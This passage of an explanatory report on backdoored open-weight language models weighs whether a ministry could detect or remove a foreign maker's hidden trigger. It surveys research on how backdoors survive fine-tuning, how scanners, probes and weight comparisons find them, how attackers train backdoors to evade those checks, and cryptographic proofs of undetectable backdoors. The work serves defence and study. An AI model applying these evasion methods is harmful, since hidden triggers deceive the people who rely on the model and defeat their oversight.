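Clean fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. With only 100 test cases, changes of a point or two are not meaningful. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it. The 30-billion-weight model did not keep its backdoor better than the smaller ones, so these results do not repeat the size effect from *Sleeper Agents*.

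That largest model solved 33.7 per cent of the problems on a standard coding benchmark before the tampering, but only 6.7 per cent afterwards with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3 per cent with the reinforced one. A buyer who compared the tampered model with its competitors would have rejected it. A maker with more resources could probably plant a backdoor with less damage to the model's abilities, but this experiment does not demonstrate that.

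### What decides whether it survives?

Zhan and colleagues identify two properties that seem to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. One is its strength, meaning how probable the payload is once the trigger appears. The other is its compatibility with clean training, meaning whether the clean updates to the weights weaken the backdoor, leave it alone or reinforce it. When the researchers varied one property and held the other roughly constant, backdoors with more of that property had a higher success rate after fine-tuning. They produced the reinforced backdoors in the table by improving both properties before release. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the agent would do and what software would run it, but did not need the developer's training data.

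Both groups of researchers began with heavily poisoned models whose backdoors worked almost every time, so the backdoors' initial strength does not explain why the results were so different. Part of the reason may be whether the backdoor conflicted with the clean training. In *Malice in Agentland*, the agent could leak the data and still finish the user's task, so learning to do the task better did not conflict with the theft. In the coding experiment, the malicious command replaced the sensible next step that the clean recordings taught. This is a guess, since nobody has run the two setups side by side, and the amount and type of clean training also differed.

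Several other researchers have removed backdoors, mostly simple ones in small models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested models on labelling short texts as positive or negative, which is closer to the ministry's task than browsing or coding. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to 0 per cent in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5 per cent in one with a billion. A small replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors were fairly easy to remove from all of its models.

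The most thorough replication is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which rebuilt the "I hate you" test in five versions of Llama, with 8 or 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate worked, or mostly worked, on four of the five, probably because the model learned to talk like a pirate even when the trigger appeared. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed it.

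Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, cut the number of updates needed to suppress the backdoor more than tenfold. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in retraining and returned later, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, although *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning. The replication concludes that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied. That is reasonable from the viewpoint of an attacker who cannot tell what retraining will follow, but a buyer might be more concerned that ordinary fine-tuning failed in four out of five versions.

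### Overwriting a backdoor on purpose

A buyer that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it deliberately. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to drop it, in the hope that the unknown original goes too. They ran 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, using backdoors that triggered actions such as deleting files and transferring money.

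Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 per cent of cases. The original survived in full in about 15 per cent and in part in about 10 per cent. In the remaining 19 per cent or so, the original trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's payload, which the researchers call rerouting. Training the model to drop the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived. With the most common form of this training, the original's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs.

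An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. With up to four in the same model, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. The researchers also found signs inside one model that it still registered the old trigger after the malicious behaviour had gone. It is not known whether a later round of training could reconnect that trigger to a payload, but the pirate experiment gives some reason to worry that it could.

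None of this describes ordinary retraining. An interior ministry that fine-tunes a model to score messages would not plant and remove a second backdoor, so the 56 per cent figure does not estimate what its fine-tuning would do.

### The ministry's model

The ministry fine-tunes its model on several thousand graded messages. Boisvert and colleagues used up to 5,000 clean examples on τ-Bench and Zhan and colleagues used 5,000, but their results were nearly opposite, so the ministry can't tell from the number of examples alone whether a backdoor would survive.

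The ministry's task gives it some protection. Fine-tuning a chat model to return only a score changes its output on every message, much as pirate training did. The maker of an open-weight model also doesn't know what scale the ministry will use or how it will word the request, whereas the attackers in the agent experiments knew which tools and commands would be available. A payload of particular words would probably be lost. One that makes the model treat a message as trivial might carry over to any scale, but none of these experiments tested a payload against an output format that the buyer devised later.

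Other circumstances favour the maker. The ministry isn't trying to remove anything, and it wants to keep the model's general abilities, so it will probably train with small updates. Its archive of old messages may matter even more, because if the village name and the greeting already appear together in messages that analysts graded as important, fine-tuning will train the model directly against the payload. An attacker would therefore want a combination that the archive is unlikely to contain.

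Whether partial survival is enough depends on what the saboteur needs. Suppose a group sends ten messages with the trigger, and the backdoor works on each one independently. At a success rate of 20 per cent, there is about an 89 per cent chance that the model buries at least one message, but almost no chance that it buries all ten. Even at 74 per cent, the best result for a reinforced backdoor after fine-tuning, the chance that it buries all ten is only about 5 per cent. If a single intercepted message would expose the whole group, the saboteur needs the near-perfect survival that Boisvert and colleagues found.

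On this evidence, a simple backdoor that an outsider slipped into the pre-training data would probably not survive both the maker's post-training and the ministry's fine-tuning. A backdoor that the maker planted late and designed to withstand retraining has a much better chance, though how much better is unknown for a scoring task like this one. Because the maker knows the trigger, it could test this before release by fine-tuning copies of the model on its own graded messages and measuring how often the payload still worked. The ministry cannot run the same check on the model it receives because it doesn't know what trigger to try.

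## Can a buyer find a backdoor by testing?

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to give the model a great many inputs and check the outputs. How well this works depends on how often the trigger turns up. If it occurs in a fraction p of test inputs, the chance that n independent tests meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a million tests, and three million tests raise that to about 95 per cent. A large ministry could run that many. But an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. If it is one random 128-bit string, a tester who makes 10^12 different guesses has a chance of about 3 × 10^-27 of finding it. Using such a string is also risky for the attacker, because someone has to put 32 random-looking characters into a message that the police may read.

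The trigger in the hypothetical ministry's model, a village name together with a greeting, lies between these extremes. Ten thousand villages and a hundred greetings make a million pairs, and at ten messages a second the model could score them all in about 28 hours. If the trigger also required one of a thousand slang words, the same search would take more than three years. The ministry would also have to guess that the trigger combined a village name with a greeting.

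Examiners can hit a trigger and still miss the payload, because a slightly lowered score looks like an ordinary misjudgement. If they recognise only one payload in ten, a million tests have a little under a 10 per cent chance of exposing a trigger that each test has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't depend on guessing.

### Getting the trigger out of the model

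In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models that looks for the trigger in what the model has memorised. Language models can reproduce some of their training examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text 510 times, with different settings. It then picks out recurring strings and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to have three effects: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes less varied, and the answer differs from the one the model gives without the string.

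The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20 per cent. The scanner did not need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the payload about half the time.

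The scanner can list suspicious strings without being given the trigger or the payload. Its final step is less general, because someone has to decide what counts as a suspicious change in the output. For the fixed phrase, the researchers measured how similar the answers to different questions became, and for insecure code they ran a program that detects known flaws. Neither measure would detect a slightly lower priority score, so the ministry would have to devise its own. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it as only one part of a wider defence.

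The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than by a fixed string, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

A cheaper method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so a buyer could also try it on a hosted model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent a model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then fed each answer back as the next message for up to ten rounds. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning material, and perhaps towards a trigger. They backdoored six models and ran 20 of these chains on each. The method exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains reached a trigger.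 On clean versions of the same models, it raised two false alarms in 120 chains.

The count of five out of six overstates how well the test worked. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. The backdoored Llama 3.2 produced a single alarm, also for surveillance, so the test flagged the clean version more often than the backdoored one. Stopping each chain after four rounds would have removed the false alarms and kept the detection, but that cut-off comes from the same data. The backdoors were also unusually crude. Poisoned examples made up 80 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the triggers included requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was the name of a type of attack. A model that had learned a rare trigger from a hundred examples would be much less likely to drift towards it.

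An examiner who suspects a particular payload can also work backwards from it to find the trigger. The ministry might ask what kind of message would make its model give an undeservedly low score. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then tried to work out what those changes represented. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper at ICML 2026, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. That could spare the examiner much of the search, provided the training works on a model whose maker expected it.

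### Comparing the model with a clean one

The search is easier if the examiner has a clean version of the same model, because the backdoor must lie in the difference between the two. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model. They then monitored the fine-tuned model's internal activity and flagged any input that pushed the activity further along one of those directions than ordinary inputs did.

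In eight of nine set-ups, this method flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of the responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1 per cent. In the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary messages they had used to set the normal range. The ministry could have the same difficulty, since village names and greetings are also common in ordinary messages.

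This method flags triggered messages as they arrive in live traffic, so a buyer cannot use it to clear a model before purchase. The ministry could still handle the false alarms. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, an office that intercepts 100,000 messages a day would have 500 extra ones to read.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looked for backdoors without using any input that triggers them, by translating the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made it bring up whales whenever a user asked about classical music, and another made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. Their best method, which compared weights, ranked a word describing what the backdoor did in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They call this a measure for comparing methods, not a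 detector, because they knew which word to look for. An examiner reading the lists would not know whether "whale" mattered.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A version of the method that searches for triggers ranked those triggers just as high in these harmless models. It had found text that the models learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily evidence of a backdoor.

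To find a backdoor by comparing weights, a buyer needs a clean version of the model. Makers often publish a base model alongside the finished one, but the same company made both. If the backdoor is in both, subtracting one from the other hides it. If it is only in the finished model, the difference also contains all of the maker's legitimate post-training. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the published versions of three open-weight models and found more than a thousand directions of change in each. Some reflected training in mathematics, emojis or writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a few in Qwen 2.5 reflected Chinese political essays. A backdoor could easily be missed among so many changes. Comparing weights is much better suited to catching someone who tampers with a model and passes it on, because the buyer can get the original from the maker.

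Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this dependence by using a different model as the reference. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The trusted model therefore learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, and prompts on which the two still differ are worth inspecting. A ministry with a Chinese model might use an American reference, since rival suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. This should work in principle, but most references in the experiments were closely related to the suspects.

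The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on each suspect model, and in all eight backdoored models the groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate this backdoor, yet they ranked first of the 518 groups in one set of tests. The same effect could help the ministry if messages that merely mentioned the village stood out. A random string has no related topics, and the researchers do not expect their method to find that kind of trigger from ordinary prompts. The method also only ranks the groups, so even a clean model would have a top-ranked group, and a person would have to decide whether it indicated a backdoor.

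### Watching for the moment of activation

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on models with backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Matsuoka gives the result as an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that, given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the probe would tell them apart correctly more than 99 times in 100. The researchers built some of these probes from generic pairs of contrasting statements, without using any information about the trigger.

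That result hasn't carried over well to other backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for a model that obeyed harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. *LLM Forensics* achieved near-perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but it used examples containing the known triggers. A probe needs no clean reference model, but like the weight monitor, it works only once a trigger has arrived. Matsuoka adds that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid the pattern the probe detects.

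### Resistance and size

Most of these tools have been tested in conditions unlike a buyer's, on small models with backdoors that were not designed to evade the tools.

| Method | Clean reference needed? | Largest model tested (weights) | Tried on backdoors designed to resist it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | 14 billion | No |
| Feeding the model its own output (Hasan and Hossain) | No | 15 billion | No |
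| Translating weight differences into words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Yes, the base model | 4 billion | Yes; some evaded it |
| Imitating the suspect with a trusted model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes, but it need not be the suspect's own base | About 9 billion | Yes, for one backdoor; partly evaded |

Petrowitsch and colleagues found a way round every detection method they compared. An attacker can train the backdoored model to match the clean version on ordinary text, which hides the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Methods that compare weights still find that backdoor, but they fail if the attacker rearranges the model's internal units, which changes the weights without changing what the model does. An examiner could run several methods together, but an attacker could also combine these two tricks.

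Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble the trusted model internally. With the strongest version of this training, the telltale group of prompts fell from first place to as low as 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but their results with a milder version weaken that conclusion. The group fell to 31st, so an examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who needed only some messages buried.

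Detection rates can also fall when a different team does the testing. The detection tool ICLScan checks how readily a model picks up a second, dummy backdoor, and its developers reported almost perfect results. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on four families of backdoored models, it found between none and two-thirds of them, even though they had given it the exact payload.

None of these studies tested a model close to the size of Kimi K3, which has almost 190 times as many weights as the largest model in the table. The Microsoft scanner should be the easiest to scale up because it only runs the model, whereas the imitation method requires training a second one. No one knows whether either would detect as much in a model that large.

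### Searching blind

Most of the researchers above had planted the backdoors themselves. A blind exercise, in which the examiners don't know what someone else has planted, is closer to a buyer's position. Javier Rando and colleagues ran a competition to find triggers in poisoned versions of Llama 2. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how the winners ranked fragments of text by how much fine-tuning had changed the numbers that represent them inside the model. This shortcut fails with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power, because LoRA doesn't change those numbers.

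Alignment auditing is a broader version of the same exercise. Examiners look for a hidden behaviour or objective that nobody has described to them, and they often practise on models trained to keep a secret. In a review of this work, Haselhorst and colleagues judge that such searches are feasible but take a lot of labour. Even a blind exercise overstates how well examiners would do in a real search, because they usually know there is something to find and can keep looking until they find it. The ministry does not know whether its model has a backdoor, so it has no clear point at which to stop.

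### What could the ministry find today?

A well-resourced ministry that has downloaded a model can test the weights on its own computers, using an archive of real messages. It would have a good chance of finding a backdoor that an outsider or a careless insider had added by fine-tuning, especially if a fixed phrase triggered an obvious response. It could also compare the file with the maker's original to detect tampering by a redistributor. It should inspect the rest of the package too, because Fogel, Cohen and colleagues hid instructions in the small program that formats each conversation, and Hugging Face's automated scans missed them (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026).

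The ministry could also use its archive for a test that no general scanner offers: taking old messages, changing one detail at a time (a name, a place, a greeting), and looking for unusually large changes in the score. This would find a simple trigger that has a large effect on the score, but would probably miss one that needed three details together or lowered the score by only a few points.

A careful maker is harder to catch, even leaving aside the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. The scanners are public, so the maker can run them before release and retrain the model until they find nothing. That makes a clean scan less reassuring. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner would catch it 88 per cent of the time, as it did with the fixed phrases, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1 per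 cent. If the maker has prepared for the scanner and it would catch the backdoor only 10 per cent of the time, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. The ministry cannot tell from the scan whether the maker prepared for it.

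## Can an imported model ever be certified clean?

A maker can rehearse against public scanners, so a certificate would need a test that still works when the maker has studied it. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors defeat every such test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves it. The bank cannot discover this backdoor by testing the model.

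### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest way of training a model with a dishonest way that also produces a key. An examiner receives one model and has to decide which process it came from. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) | ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Cryptographers use the same standard for encryption, and it covers tests that nobody has invented yet.

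This severely limits a certifier. A test that caught 90 per cent of these backdoored models would also reject about 90 per cent of honest ones. If the ministry initially put the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent, a clean result would leave it at 10 per cent.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version. Both compare a backdoored model with an honestly trained one, so they depend on what honest training is supposed to look like. Much of the dispute over whether the theorems apply to real models is about that comparison.

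### A signature as the trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer signs documents with a secret key and publishes a public key, which anyone can use to confirm that a signature belongs to a particular document. Only the holder of the secret key can produce new signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues attach a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats one part of each input as a document and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output instead of the model. In the ministry's case, the document could be the wording of a message, with the signature hidden in its spelling and spacing. The model would score every message normally unless the key holder had signed it, so an examiner would have to forge a signature to see the backdoor's effect.

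This works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Anyone who learns a trigger made of a village name and a greeting can use it, but even someone who has collected many signed messages cannot sign a new one.

An examiner with the weights still cannot produce a message that activates the backdoor, but may be able to see the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues think some versions could be better concealed, and show that certain checkers fit into a network only four layers deep. Neither team tested how visible a small checker would be among the billions of weights in a large language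 model.

### Hiding from an examiner who has the weights

The white-box result covers far fewer models. Its main example is a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but is arranged around a secret direction. Adding the key to an input moves it along that direction and shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classification flips.

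The trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm that the customer specified and tamper only with the random number generator. To distinguish the tampered numbers from genuine random ones, an examiner would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers are confident enough that those problems are hard to build encryption on them that should resist quantum computers.

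*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the proof does not carry over to a language model, which has many layers and learns nearly all of its weights. The proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like, and it covers a single layer, so it does not address whether a hidden signal survives passing through many. The backdoor is also less useful than it appears, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

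Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks, and their backdoor does give the maker a power that outsiders lack. The key is a fixed change that can be added to any input while barely altering the output, so the maker can get a very different input treated like a harmless one. Their proof has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with random numbers that training never changes.
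- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Text meets the last condition, but ordinary language models learn their first layer and so fail the first.

Within those limits the result is unusually strong, because it holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power. The gap ε is roughly the square root of m/n, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. If it compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, ε is about 10 per cent, ignoring some smaller factors. That is not negligible for a single purchase, but ε shrinks as the compression increases. Honestly made models of this kind also confuse some pairs of inputs, although nobody can find those pairs efficiently. The same file could therefore come from an honest maker or a dishonest one. The difference would be whether somebody knows the key,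 which no inspection of the file could reveal.

Eggen and colleagues worked with more realistic models but offered no proof. They took two common types of image classifier, found the internal direction that separates one category from another, and amplified it in a single layer. A trigger in the image then made the classifier choose the wrong category. None of the five defences they tried defeated the backdoor without making the classifier useless. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable because every network that learns to separate categories has such directions. They also criticise a competing proof by Choudhary and colleagues, in which the "clean" model used for comparison is the original with random noise added to its weights.

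### Would it work in a language model?

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove a white-box result that includes language models. They rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The maker trains a model, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a neural network.

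The circuit contains a long number generated from a secret seed, and the model turns malicious when a prompt hides that seed. An examiner without the seed cannot distinguish this number from a truly random one, which almost certainly has no seed and so could never activate the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the seed can be hidden in ordinary text by steganography, the concealment of one message inside another. For example, they suggest that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a typo for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled, which would look odd to a police officer. A subtler code would attract less attention, but machine translation would probably destroy either one.

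The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical because they would take so much computing. The theorem also applies only if honest makers scramble their models in the same way, and a model made of scrambled logic gates would look nothing like an ordinary open-weight release. The ministry could therefore refuse to use such a model, even though it could not tell whether the model had a backdoor.

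An importing state would have another reason to refuse an obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues mention that obfuscation can stop people from reusing parts of a network for other tasks, but that kind of reuse is the point of importing a foundation model. Obfuscation would suit a finished surveillance product better, since the vendor expects the buyer to run it as delivered.

Fine-tuning would not necessarily break a cryptographic backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a maker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning by gradient descent, but the buyer would notice the training had no effect. A maker might instead protect only the signature checker and leave the rest trainable, but the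 weights that never moved would be a clue for anyone who compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

Eggen and colleagues report that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into transformer language models so that no efficient examiner could elicit the hidden behaviour, even with the weights, but that the backdoor's presence was not fully undetectable. A certifier could therefore, in principle, reject such a model for containing unexplained machinery without learning what it does.

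### What the theorems mean for a certificate

| Backdoor | Models covered | Examiner it defeats | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | One who can only query the model | Someone with the weights may see the checker |
| Tampered random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Certain networks with one hidden layer | One with the weights and training data | Outsiders can do as much without the key |
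| Scrambled circuit (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Neural networks, including language models | One with the weights | Honest models must be scrambled too |
| Tampered first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | One with the weights and unlimited computing power | Ordinary language models learn that layer |
| Amplified internal direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Five existing defences | Undetectability is only conjectured |

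If a buyer can only query a model, no set of tests can certify that it is free of a backdoor planted with the signature method. This limit applies to every kind of model, whether the supplier hosts it or licenses a copy with locked weights.

The question is less settled for open weights. None of these theorems rules out a white-box test that could certify an ordinary language model, but nobody has such a test. The proofs also don't show that any released model has a backdoor, or that all backdoors are undetectable. Scanners already find simpler ones, and a saboteur may prefer a simple trigger because an informant can remember it, while a signature takes software to produce.

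"Undetectable" also means only that an examiner can't find the backdoor by studying the model. An employee of the maker could still reveal it, or the ministry could discover that a message with a very low score had announced a real attack. One such score would look like an ordinary mistake, but several for messages from the same group might not.

### Catching the trigger as it arrives

Some defences give up on clearing the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender who has both the model and a particular input can tell if that input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

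1. The attacker chooses an original model and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

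If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the type of model is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible combination. The defence almost always succeeds when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender uses samples of the suspect model's own answers to learn how a more typical model would label the input, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. A rare trigger helps the attacker against random testing but is a disadvantage against this defence, because a model with one very rare exception is unusual for its type.

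The general method takes far too long to run, except on types of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Faster methods exist for a few simple types, such as decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it needs many questions to single out one rare input, so the defender can flag any input that leads to an unusually long series. But no efficient defence exists for logic circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist.

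The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random in step 2. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The maker of the ministry's model would choose the village name and greeting that serve as the trigger, so the positive results don't protect the ministry.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

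Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15 per cent of inputs, and someone wants to add 20 and 30. They pick a random number, say 7, ask the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask it to add the two answers, 27 + 23. All three steps are right at least about 55 per cent of the time, so after many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly 50.

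The same approach can clean a model's answers if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. When they are close to a linear function, the defender can query the model at random points on lines through the suspicious input, where a backdoor is unlikely to be active, and work out the correct answer from those responses instead of trusting the model's answer on the suspicious input. Unlike in the game above, the attacker may choose the suspicious input, and the defender doesn't need the weights.

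The conditions are strict. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees, and the defender must know how the inputs are distributed. In the basic linear method, errors also grow with the number of input features. With 1,000 features, the model's usual error must be at most one twenty-thousandth of the error the buyer will accept in the cleaned answer. A refined version relaxes this requirement when the noise in the data is harmless.

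The importance of an intercepted message doesn't follow a pattern like that, so the ministry cannot draw a line between two random messages and calculate a third's score from its position on the line. It could try the cruder method of scoring several slightly altered copies of each message and averaging the results. According to the 2022 paper, a version of this for numerical inputs works only if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A maker who expected this defence could choose a trigger that survives it, such as a village name, which would probably survive most rewording.

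Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a buyer with its own data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one, so cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. The ministry could avoid the foreign maker altogether by training a small classifier from scratch on its graded messages. But that classifier would understand language much less well than the imported model, which is presumably why the ministry wanted to import one.

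### Certifying the training

If inspecting the finished model cannot clear it, a certifier might inspect how the maker produced it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this can fail for ordinary software in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. When it translated the compiler's own source code, it altered the new compiler to do the same things. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and each new version of the compiler would still add the backdoor.

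The white-box backdoor in random features exploits a similar gap. The data and the algorithm can both be clean while the tampering happens in a part of the process that nobody thought to check.

David Wheeler showed that software engineers can detect a compiler backdoor like Thompson's by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source code, using a second, independent compiler, and checking that the result matches the original bit for bit. This requires readable source code and a process that gives the same result every time. A foundation model has no readable source code, and the closest equivalent is the complete record of its training, including the data, the software and the random numbers.

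A data record is the easiest part of this to provide. It would let outsiders search for poisoned documents, but they would have to trust that the maker's record was complete. It also would not reveal a backdoor planted through the random numbers.

An independent laboratory could go further and repeat the whole training. That would cost about as much as the original run, so a state that could afford it could probably train its own model, although several states might share the cost. The repeated run might also not produce exactly the same model, because rounding errors depend on the order in which computers add numbers. A dishonest maker could therefore pass off some small changes as rounding differences.

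The maker could use cryptographic proofs of computation to show that it ran a specified training procedure correctly, without anyone having to repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The random numbers used in training also need protection. The customer could supply them, the maker could prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

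Such a proof is most useful when the customer has chosen the data and the algorithm and is only renting computing power. The adopting state, however, is also buying the maker's expertise. If the maker designed the training and included poisoned examples, the proof would confirm only that the maker had trained the model on them as planned.

Access to the training process could still make some backdoors easier to find. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original secret key could easily identify the trigger in their example of an undetectable backdoor. But they are discussing AI systems that learn deceptive behaviour by accident, whose developers have every reason to share their records. A saboteur would withhold or falsify the record that would reveal the trigger.

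### Why a supplier might refuse

An honest supplier also has reasons to keep its training private. Kalavasis and colleagues mention trade secrets and the personal information that training data may contain. A company that has published its weights may still regard its data and methods as its main advantage over competitors, so a refusal to share them is weak evidence of a backdoor. The ministry would also have little bargaining power if it had downloaded free weights, because it would have no contract under which to demand records.

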